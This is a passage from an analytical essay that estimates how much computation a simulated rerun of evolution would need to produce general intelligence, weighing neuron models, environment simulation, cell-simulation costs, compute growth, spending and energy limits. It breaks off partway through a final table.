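They gave the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure is right (10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44), but the lower one is a thousand times too small. The least demanding neuron model in their list gives 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second. That is six orders of magnitude below their simple model, and they allowed for a reduction of only two or three.

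The mistake does not affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, so even the printed minimum was 10^15 times its speed.

A required speed is awkward to compare with other estimates, because it depends on the arbitrary choice to finish in a year. Multiplying by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total FLOP:

| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
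|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups as single units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Extremely simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

### Cotra's worms

The evolution anchor comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra multiplied a length of time by the amount of brain activity going on, but began with worms rather than insects.

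The first nervous systems probably appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. She assumed that our average ancestor over this period was tiny, with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a kind of small roundworm. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she allowed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, so she took 10^21 as the typical population. The total is

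10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

For comparison, Cotra calculated that the brains of today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, which is close to the 10^25 for the worms. But the human population was far smaller for nearly all of our history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same, so she used the worms' figure for the whole period.

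Cotra's 10^41 is a total number of FLOP, while Shulman and Bostrom's printed range of 10^31 to 10^44 is a speed in FLOP per second, so her figure only appears to be near the top of their range. In total FLOP, it is about a third of their least demanding case and ten orders of magnitude below their most demanding one.

Cotra's estimate is close to Shulman and Bostrom's lowest one partly by luck. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons between them, roughly a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's number. But she assumes about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, against 1 FLOP/s in their lowest estimate, and the two differences cancel. The remaining difference is that they counted a billion years and she counted about a third of that. Using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would have raised Cotra's total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP, so the choice of neuron model matters far more than the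 choice between worms and insects.

Ahuja and Schmidt instead started with the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of the human body or the human brain. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, a little below Cotra's estimate. However, the agreement is weak support for these figures. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Over a billion years, that would be enough energy for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's bounds can be right only if less than a millionth of the energy went into anything that counts as computing, and it is hard to separate computing from the rest of biology.

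By Cotra's measure, training GPT-6 Astra took as much computing as about a minute and a half of evolution. The New Carlisle data centre, running at full capacity, would need about five trillion years to perform 10^41 operations.

### How much of this could a programmer skip?

Those totals describe a rerun that keeps all of evolution's inefficiencies, and evolution was an extremely inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list many kinds of waste. Much of natural selection went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Harmful mutations kept recurring after killing their carriers countless times. Even where intelligence helped, it had drawbacks, since large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. In dangerous places, where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little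 time to become useful.

A programmer could avoid much of this. The program could reward problem-solving directly, make its tests gradually harder, and use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. It could also stop a test early, because judging a creature's ability probably doesn't require simulating its whole life. Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depended on how many the habitat could feed, and was probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival was also a noisy test, because clever animals often died by bad luck.

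Shulman and Bostrom could find no good basis for estimating how much computing all this would save, and wrote that the savings might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Such different answers can arise because separate savings multiply. Suppose there are five independent kinds of waste. If removing each one cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten, the total saving is five orders of magnitude. If each cuts it by a factor of a hundred, the saving is ten orders, and at a factor of a hundred thousand each it is 25. Nobody has measured any of these factors for the evolution of intelligence, and they may overlap, in which case multiplying them exaggerates the saving.

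The consequences differ enormously:

| Saving | Total FLOP with the cheapest neurons | Total FLOP with the most detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^26 |

If the computing needed were cut by five orders of magnitude, the version that needs the least computing would still take New Carlisle 150 million years. A cut of ten orders of magnitude would reduce that to 1,500 years. With a cut of 25, even the most detailed version would take less than a week.

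The table's figure of 3 × 10^16 FLOP is hard to believe. A single H100 chip performs that many operations in half a minute, and researchers have run evolutionary algorithms for far longer without producing anything close to human intelligence. The possible savings may be smaller than the table assumes, or useful neurons may require more computation. It is also possible that such an efficient search exists but nobody has found it. Someone has to invent the methods that would produce Shulman and Bostrom's savings, because faster computers alone won't. In the worst case, they estimate, those methods would have to reduce the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

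Cotra did not lower her estimate to account for possible improvements on natural selection, although she thought they would be fairly straightforward. She had also left out some of the computing required, such as that for evolving whatever came before neurons, and she treated the two omissions as roughly offsetting each other. She called this a fudge.

### A better search, or a different one?

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gives two reasons to expect that machine learning could match evolution's results with much less computing. Machine learning can build in human knowledge, which lets it skip long stretches of evolution. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, also searches much more efficiently than evolutionary algorithms.

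Gradient descent gets more information from each test than an evolutionary algorithm, which gets only a score. It calculates whether strengthening each connection in a network would make the network's errors larger or smaller, and this takes roughly three times as much computing as running the network. An evolutionary algorithm that altered a million connections one at a time would need a million runs to collect the same information. Gradient descent could therefore reduce the computing needed by a factor of more than 100,000, and the saving grows with the size of the network. In practice the gap is narrower, because an evolutionary algorithm can change many connections at once and doesn't need to know the effect of every one.

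Another essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, says that evolution used its compute in a "shockingly inefficient manner". Animals learn a lot during their lives, but before human culture, almost none of it reached the next generation. A computer program can copy what one agent has learned into the next.

Cotra saw some evidence that AI researchers could need far less computing than evolution did in AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to less than a second of evolution by her measure, yet it played better than nearly all human players. If AI research were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

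This is good evidence that some methods need far less computing than evolution did, but it does less to support a plan to simulate evolution. AlphaStar began by imitating records of human games, and language models begin with human writing, so both start from things that evolved minds had already produced. Gradient descent also can't be used unchanged in a simulated ecosystem, because it requires a way to trace how each connection affects the score, and no simple formula links one connection in a creature's brain to the creature's number of grandchildren. As a programmer replaces more of evolution with gradient descent and human data, the project becomes one of the alternatives to simulating evolution. Hobbhahn drew a similar lesson. He cut the weight of the evolution anchor in his forecast from Cotra's 10% to 3%, without offering a lower estimate of the computing needed to rerun evolution.

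### A search needs somewhere to look

Gradient descent normally adjusts the strengths of connections inside a network whose layout, or *architecture*, somebody has already chosen. Evolution had to find the architecture too, which is the basis of an objection that raises the estimate. Jennifer Lin argues in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022) that rerunning evolution requires a defined set of possible brain designs for the program to search, and that nobody knows how to define such a set.

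As Ahuja and Schmidt report, Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. In a brain, signals run backwards as well as forwards through a tangled network, activity changes from moment to moment by rules that seem more complicated than those of artificial networks, and the wiring changes during life. If the programmer defines the space too narrowly, it may contain nothing that can become generally intelligent, in which case no amount of computing will help. If the space is too broad, the program may never find the few designs that work.

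Lin suggested getting an upper bound by imagining a search through every possible design. Such a bound is useless even for a worm. With 302 neurons there are 90,902 possible one-way connections, each present or absent, so there are 2^90,902 possible wiring diagrams, or about 10^27,364. Baum's very rough estimate, which Shulman and Bostrom cite, is that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Evolution can't have found brains by trying everything, so it must have generated variations in which useful designs were reasonably common. As Baum points out, genes control how a brain grows rather than listing its connections one by one, so a small mutation can change a whole region in an orderly way. A simulation without something comparable could perform 10^41 FLOP without making progress.

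*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that today's automated searches adjust a handful of settings, such as the number of layers, inside an algorithm that people designed. This keeps the amount of computing manageable, but people have to understand enough about intelligence to design the rest of the algorithm. Much of the appeal of simulated evolution was that they wouldn't need that understanding.

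Ahuja and Schmidt recorded Lin's objection as a reason to raise the anchor, but could not say by how much. A commenter on Lin's review thought the dispute came down to intuition. By the commenter's account, Lin gave about a 50% chance that the brain has some special architecture that researchers would fail to find by imitating evolution, even with 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's figure was closer to 10%, and the commenter considered 5% generous, given the history of AI.

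That history shows that fairly simple architectures can do a lot. But people designed those architectures and then trained them by gradient descent, mostly on human data. The history is therefore good evidence against Lin on whether AI needs a brain-like design, but much weaker evidence on whether a program could find a good design by itself, starting with something like a worm.

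## Must the surrounding world be simulated too?

A programmer who simulates evolution must calculate everything that a simulated animal sees, touches or eats, whereas natural selection took place in a world that already had gravity, weather, food and predators. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP for repeating evolution covers only what goes on inside nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody can work out what a neuron does without knowing what reaches it from outside. A computer that runs AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as the network that chooses the moves, and a computer that simulates animals likewise has to keep track of their surroundings.

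Brains also need bodies. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Jennifer Lin listed sensors and limbs among the things a rerun of evolution would have to include. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect simulating them to hold up progress, but she thought the surroundings might take a significant share of the computing. Bodies also solve problems without neurons, as an immune system does when it adapts to a new infection. Anyone whose estimate counts only neurons has to treat the rest of the body as part of the environment.

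Cotra's estimates assume that nearly all the computing goes into running the agent and very little into its world. She noted that programs that play video games use roughly as much computing as the games do, and she saw no reason why the games' computing needs would have to grow faster than the programs'. Her assumption is reasonable for agents with large brains, but almost all the animals in her evolution anchor are worms, which have very small ones.

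### One game or a planet full of them

Sempere gave two examples of how much computing power a simulated world might need. The video game Minecraft needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the other extreme, a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulates only the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for examples like these by multiplying the speed of the hardware by the 10^16 seconds since nervous systems appeared. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere, which they based on an older machine, Japan's Earth Simulator. Adding both to 10^41 FLOP leaves the rounded total unchanged.

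The atmosphere figure is too high, because the Earth Simulator needed only 25 minutes to simulate a day of weather. Each simulated second took about 5 × 10^11 FLOP, the same as a second of Minecraft. Simulating a planet's weather can take as little computation as running a video game because the model treats an enormous volume of air as a single unit, so it leaves out anything as small as a hiding place or a trail of scent. The Minecraft figure is low because it covers only one copy of the game, which could not hold 10^21 worms.

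In one reply to Sempere, a much more generous allowance for the world still makes little difference. Cotra's worms perform 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Adding 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would raise the total by 40%, which is far less than the uncertainty in her estimate. Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is more than enough to run Minecraft on every plot, including the oceans. A well-designed program could also use less computation on empty plots and more on crowded ones.

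An average plot would hold 200 million worms, so each worm's share of the computing allowance for the surrounding world would be 4,000 FLOP/s, less than half of what its nervous system uses. If every worm needed surroundings that took as much computation as Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. But if only ten billion animals of about human size needed detailed surroundings, each could have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 800 times what Minecraft requires. So the reply works if a very crude simulation of soil is enough for worms.

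It also treats the plots as separate. Animals, water and smells cross from one plot to the next, so neighbouring processors must constantly exchange information, and a plot that the program has neglected must still be in a plausible state when an animal enters it. This takes memory and communication, which a count of FLOP does not include. CMIP (2026), an international project that compares climate models, warns that a supercomputer's peak speed does not easily translate into speed on real applications. The problem is worse on chips built for AI. An Nvidia A100 reaches about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, but only about 10^13 on the high-precision arithmetic common in physical simulation.

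The surrounding world also limits how much computation programmers can save by simulating the brains more efficiently. Suppose that simpler neurons cut the brains' share from 10^25 to 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, a factor of ten billion. If the world still takes 4 × 10^24, the total falls by a factor of only 3.5. Some changes, such as using fewer animals or shorter tests, would reduce the computation needed for the world too. But the large reductions that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for can't come from the brains alone, and progress in machine learning may do little to reduce the computation needed to simulate physics.

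### Counting the whole planet

Two other estimates start with the planet instead of adding a world to Cotra's worms. Ege Erdil's is based on energy. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year would therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.

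As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Erdil then made four reductions:

| Reason | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use much more energy than the minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total would be 10^43 with all the largest reductions and 10^46 with all the smallest. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil presents the result as a deliberately loose upper limit on evolution's computation.

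Ahuja and Schmidt list 10^45 as an estimate for simulating the whole Earth, but say that it probably leaves out the computation needed for the environment. The calculation puts an upper limit on how much information processing could have happened on Earth. A computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used, so Earth's energy budget might not be enough to simulate Earth. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield conjectures that simulating any complex system takes more energy than the system itself uses. He estimates that simulating a robot with a nervous system the size of a nematode's takes about 2,000 times as much energy as a real worm uses.

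The largest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues that because DNA is what evolves, a true upper limit requires simulating molecules. It allows 10^28 atoms per person and ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one calculation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the sum is

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP.

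The post itself gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct as a probable typing error.

Even as an estimate for molecular simulation, 10^60 is too low. It is based on 10^44 atoms, but Earth's atmosphere alone has about twice that many. One calculation per atom per second is also far too few, as the post acknowledges, because every atom responds to the atoms around it. Molecular simulations typically advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so simulating one second takes about 5 × 10^14 steps. Even at one FLOP per atom per step, the total would be 5 × 10^74. According to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, researchers can simulate only short periods of a cell's life at this level of detail.

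### The price of one bacterium

Researchers have measured how much computing a slightly coarser simulation takes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the complete life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists had reduced to fewer than 500 genes. The model follows molecules through three-dimensional space as the cell grows, copies its DNA and divides, but it averages their motion instead of tracking individual atoms. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the length of the simulated cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one.

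The real cycle lasts 105 minutes. QCB (2026), the research centre behind the project, says each simulated cycle took four to six days on two graphics processors, and all 50 runs used 15,000 processor hours in total. A six-day run is about 80 times slower than the real cycle. Simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the running time until the researchers ran that step on a separate processor.

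ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* identifies the processors as A100s. At 10^13 FLOP/s each, the 300 processor hours per cell come to about 10^19 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second. This is the chips' capacity, and the program probably used only part of it. The capacity per simulated second is still more than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for a human brain, and the simulation was of a bacterium, which has no nervous system.

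A nematode has about a thousand cells. If simulating each one took only as much computation as the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, the worm's body would need nearly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, compared with 10^4 FLOP/s for its nervous system. Animal cells are much larger and more complicated, so the real figure would be higher. Bacteria and similar cells are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Simulating the world's 5 × 10^30 such cells for 10^16 seconds would take about 10^62 FLOP, a hundred times what simulating life atom by atom would supposedly take.

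An earlier model shows how quickly the computation required grows with detail. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. Simulating one cell division took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the living cell takes to divide. The model split the cell's machinery into 28 modules and solved each one separately for every second of the cell's life, without placing the molecules in realistic positions. If each core performed 10^10 FLOP/s, a simulated second took about 10^12 FLOP. The three-dimensional model used over a thousand times as much. This comparison is rough because the bacteria and the computers differ.

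Winfield says from long experience of writing simulators that each additional 1% of fidelity adds far more than 1% to the cost, and he suspects that the cost of perfect fidelity would be infinite. He compares it to hi-fi audio, where reproducing the sound of a Stradivarius perfectly would cost more than hiring the violin and someone to play it.

Simple grid models behave this way. Halving a grid's spacing requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so it takes 16 times as much computation. If it also halves the error, going from 90% to 91% fidelity takes about 50% more computation, but going from 98% to 99% takes 16 times as much, and no finite amount reaches 100%. Better numerical methods can reduce these increases. However, Winfield's figure includes the programmer's work as well as the computer's, and faster hardware doesn't reduce the programmer's work. The Illinois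 team likewise relied on years of experiments to find out what its model should contain.

### How the world compares with the agent

Simulating both the agent and its environment takes 1 + *R* times as much computation as simulating the agent alone, where *R* is the ratio of the environment's computation to the agent's.

Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, suggested judging the omission of the surrounding world by how much computation simulating it would add. An extra 10% would be within the precision of the estimate. If the world needs as much computation as the agents, the omission is concerning. If it needs ten times as much, the omission is a mistake, and at 10^10 times it is "a disaster".

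This comparison uses two agents, a worm whose nervous system takes 10^4 FLOP/s to simulate and an agent with a human-sized brain that takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Each agent has a world to itself, which can be one of three kinds. The first is a board game with one move a second, where each update of the board takes perhaps 10^4 FLOP. The second is a video game with simple physics that takes 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the same as Minecraft. The third is a millilitre of seawater containing a million bacteria, each simulated in as much detail as in the simulation of JCVI-syn3A.

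| World | FLOP per simulated second | *R* for the worm | *R* for the human-sized brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 10^4 | 1 | 10^-11 |
| Video game with simple physics | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^7 | 0.0005 |
| Chemically detailed seawater | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^6 |

Cotra's assumption holds for the human-sized brain in both games. But simulating the video game takes 50 million times as much computation as simulating one worm. Sharing one copy of the game among a million worms would bring the ratio down to 50, and the reply to Sempere depends on putting 200 million worms in each plot. In chemically detailed seawater, most of the computation goes to the world, whichever agent is in it.

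A program that begins with worms and ends with something like people would therefore use most of its early computing to simulate the world, unless it kept that world very simple. Simulating the brains would take most of the computing only later.

### Worlds built for thinking

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs a realistic world. AI programs already work in very abstract ones, such as systems of symbolic mathematics and tournaments of simple games. They concede that a sceptic could insist on something close to the environment in which our ancestors evolved, and that simulating it down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. But they think the world that imitates nature most closely is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. A world designed to reward reasoning, rather than fast instincts or sharp eyesight, could work better and need much less computing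 power.

Shulman and Bostrom seem right that a simulation could leave out most of the detail in nature. An animal's intelligence probably doesn't depend on the exact position of every molecule in a pond. Their argument that an abstract world would be enough is weaker, because they give no example of one that has produced general intelligence. AlphaGo became extremely good at Go, but its world contained nothing else. A designer who leaves out most of nature also has to know which parts matter.

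Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligent life, then estimating the computing power needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and gave up. They considered simulating only the detail that our ancestors' senses could detect, but that would leave out microbes and other organisms that shaped animals' evolution without being perceived. They also noted that the evolution anchor is appealing because it measures something that actually happened. An estimate for a smaller, simplified world would be a guess about what might work, because evolution's success on Earth would no longer support it.

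A programmer could avoid simulating the world by giving the simulated creatures robot bodies, so that they evolve in the real world as animals did. Shulman and Bostrom reject this because real bodies operate in real time, and repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild. Recordings of the world, such as text and video, are another alternative to simulating it, but they don't respond to what an agent does. To replace a responsive world, the recordings would have to include the result of every action the agent might try.

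*The Temporal Singularity* estimates the computing needed to run a small society of artificial minds that advances science and technology faster than people can. The estimate depends on assuming "negligible environment overhead", meaning that simulating the world around the minds adds almost no computation. The paper allows 10^16 FLOP/s for each mind, so a hundred minds running in real time need 10^18 FLOP/s. For tens to hundreds of minds running faster than real time, it estimates 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures also exclude the computing needed to produce minds with general intelligence, which the paper takes as given.

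The assumption is reasonable if the society works only on mathematics. The paper suggests that such theoretical work may need little contact with the outside world. But if the minds wanted to study living cells without leaving the simulation, simulating one millilitre of the chemically detailed seawater would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 1,700 times as much as the hundred minds need, and more than the top of the paper's range.

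The paper proposes letting people or machines outside the simulation carry out the experiments and send back the results. The laboratory then doesn't have to be simulated, but the society's experiments can go no faster than they would in the real world. If the society runs a hundred times faster than real time, its members will wait a hundred of their own days for a bacterial culture that takes one day to grow.

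## When could computers supply that much, and with what energy?

If computing power grows by a steady factor each year, the wait for a computation of any size follows from a short formula:

years to wait = log10(compute needed / compute available) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

A project that needs a thousand times today's compute has to wait six years if compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If it needs ten times that much, the wait grows by only two years, but if growth is half as fast, the wait doubles to twelve. Over long periods, the growth rate therefore matters more than the exact requirement.

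Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate in 2012, using computing speeds rather than totals. They started from the 10^16 FLOP/s of Japan's K computer and the recent growth rate of ordinary computers, which had taken about 6.7 years to gain an order of magnitude. At that rate, reaching their printed minimum of 10^31 FLOP/s, 15 orders of magnitude higher, would take 100 years. Reaching the corrected minimum of 10^34 would take 121 years, and their maximum of 10^44 would take 188. They thought that more machines, specialised chips or longer runs could add only a few orders of magnitude.

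Builders have already used much of that extra allowance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is five orders of magnitude more than the K computer had 14 years earlier, whereas the 6.7-year rule allows for an increase of two. Most of the difference comes from installing vast numbers of specialised chips and using lower-precision arithmetic. A forecast that extends the past decade's growth assumes that builders can keep adding chips and lowering precision.

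### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The product of these rates is 5.2, close to the growth in compute. Higher spending contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and better performance per dollar contributes 0.17, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending more money.

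The growth figure for performance per dollar covers only 2023 to 2025, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI found that a dollar bought hardly more computing in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023, but that the amount then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The world's stock of AI chips is a much larger starting point than any one training run. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, which would make the total about 50 million now. If they all ran at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4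 orders of magnitude.

The table below gives the wait in years from the end of 2026. The first and last columns of waiting times start from GPT-6 Astra's training run, rounded to 10^27 FLOP, and the middle one starts from the combined computing power of all the world's chips.

| Compute needed (FLOP) | Largest training run, growing 5× a year | All the world's AI chips for a year, growing 2.5× a year | Largest training run on a fixed budget, growing 1.49× a year |
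|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| 10^35 | 11 | 12 | 47 |
| 10^41 | 20 | 27 | 82 |
| 10^45 | 26 | 37 | 106 |

Under the first of these forecasts, a rerun of evolution at 10^41 FLOP is 20 years away, within a 25-year horizon, but on a fixed budget it is 82 years away.

### Who would pay for it?

The New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion and could perform about 10^29 FLOP in five years at full capacity, so each dollar buys roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, excluding electricity. At that rate, the computing used to train GPT-6 Astra would cost about $300 million. If present trends continued for 20 years, a dollar would buy about 3,000 times as much computing, but the largest run would be 10^14 times bigger. That run would cost about $10^19, or roughly 100,000 times the world's current annual economic output.

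Spending will reach its limits long before then. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. The big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If all AI spending grew that fast, it would equal today's entire world output in about nine years.

The companies that pay for most of this are already running short of cash for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but lenders will expect the data centres to earn the money back.

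A few developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But this growth in share has to stop soon. In Epoch AI's example, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If theirs quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. From then on, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending each year, even with better chips.

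Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that this accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

There are some signs that growth is already slowing. The capacity of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees weak evidence of a further slowdown, which may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. The record for computation used in a single training run has also risen slowly. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and GPT-6 Astra took less than twice as much. The record may only appear to have risen slowly, because developers have disclosed so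 little about their newest models.

Rapid growth in spending could last much longer if AI made the world much richer. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, investment in AI automates more work, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more AI. The model also includes constraints such as energy shortages and the heating of the environment by so much computation. Such growth might one day pay for a rerun of evolution. But AI would already have to be capable enough to transform the economy, and presumably some other method would have produced it, so the rerun would come too late to be a practical route to AI.

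More plausibly, the largest runs would keep growing fivefold a year through 2030, and afterwards only as fast as chips improve. They would reach about 6 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030 and cost around $40 billion each. With budgets fixed at that level, they would reach 6 × 10^30 FLOP ten years from now and 2 × 10^33 in 25 years. A government willing to spend a trillion dollars could by then have 25 times as much, about 5 × 10^34. A run of 10^35 FLOP would come within the $40 billion budget 35 years from now, and one of 10^41 in 70 years.

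Even this assumes that performance per dollar will keep rising 49% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. At that rate, the $40 billion budget would buy only 2 × 10^32 FLOP in 25 years. Some of the past gains in raw speed also came from using fewer bits per number. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and there is little room to go lower.

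Physical simulation benefits less from progress in AI chips, because it often needs high-precision arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, and that of 64-bit arithmetic every 2.05 to 3.79 years. Release prices have doubled about every five years. Together, these trends imply that performance per dollar doubles every two years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 3.5 to 15 years for 64-bit. Memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Simulating brains may therefore become affordable much sooner than simulating a detailed world for them.

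### The energy bill

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.74 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates each H100 at a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Together, these figures give about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per joule of data-centre energy, including cooling. Programs rarely reach that peak speed, so 10^12 FLOP per joule is a reasonable round figure for useful work.

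At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. Winfield gives the world's total energy use in 2010 as 539 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), so the rerun would take nearly 190 million years of energy use at that rate. At today's somewhat higher rate, it would still take well over 100 million years. Capturing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply enough energy in about 18,000 years.

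Better chips will greatly reduce the energy needed. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures don't quite agree, since growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in about two years, but the rate seems to be between 30% and 40% a year.

Physics limits how far that can go. To work reliably, a digital switch needs about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules each time it operates, because with much less energy random thermal motion would flip it by accident. The wires between switches use energy too. If they account for nine-tenths of the total, and one FLOP takes 1,000 switching operations, each FLOP needs at least 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. That limits conventional chips to a little under 10^15 FLOP per joule, about a thousand times better than today's data centres. At present rates of improvement,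 chips would reach that limit in 20 to 27 years.

The Landauer limit, the least energy that can erase a bit, is lower still, at 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. With 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the top of Erdil's range, a FLOP needs 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, so a perfect machine would do about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. The next table shows how long the world's energy use in 2010 would have to continue to power each total:

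| Compute needed (FLOP) | Present data centres (10^12 FLOP per joule) | Limit for conventional chips (10^15) | Landauer limit, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP |
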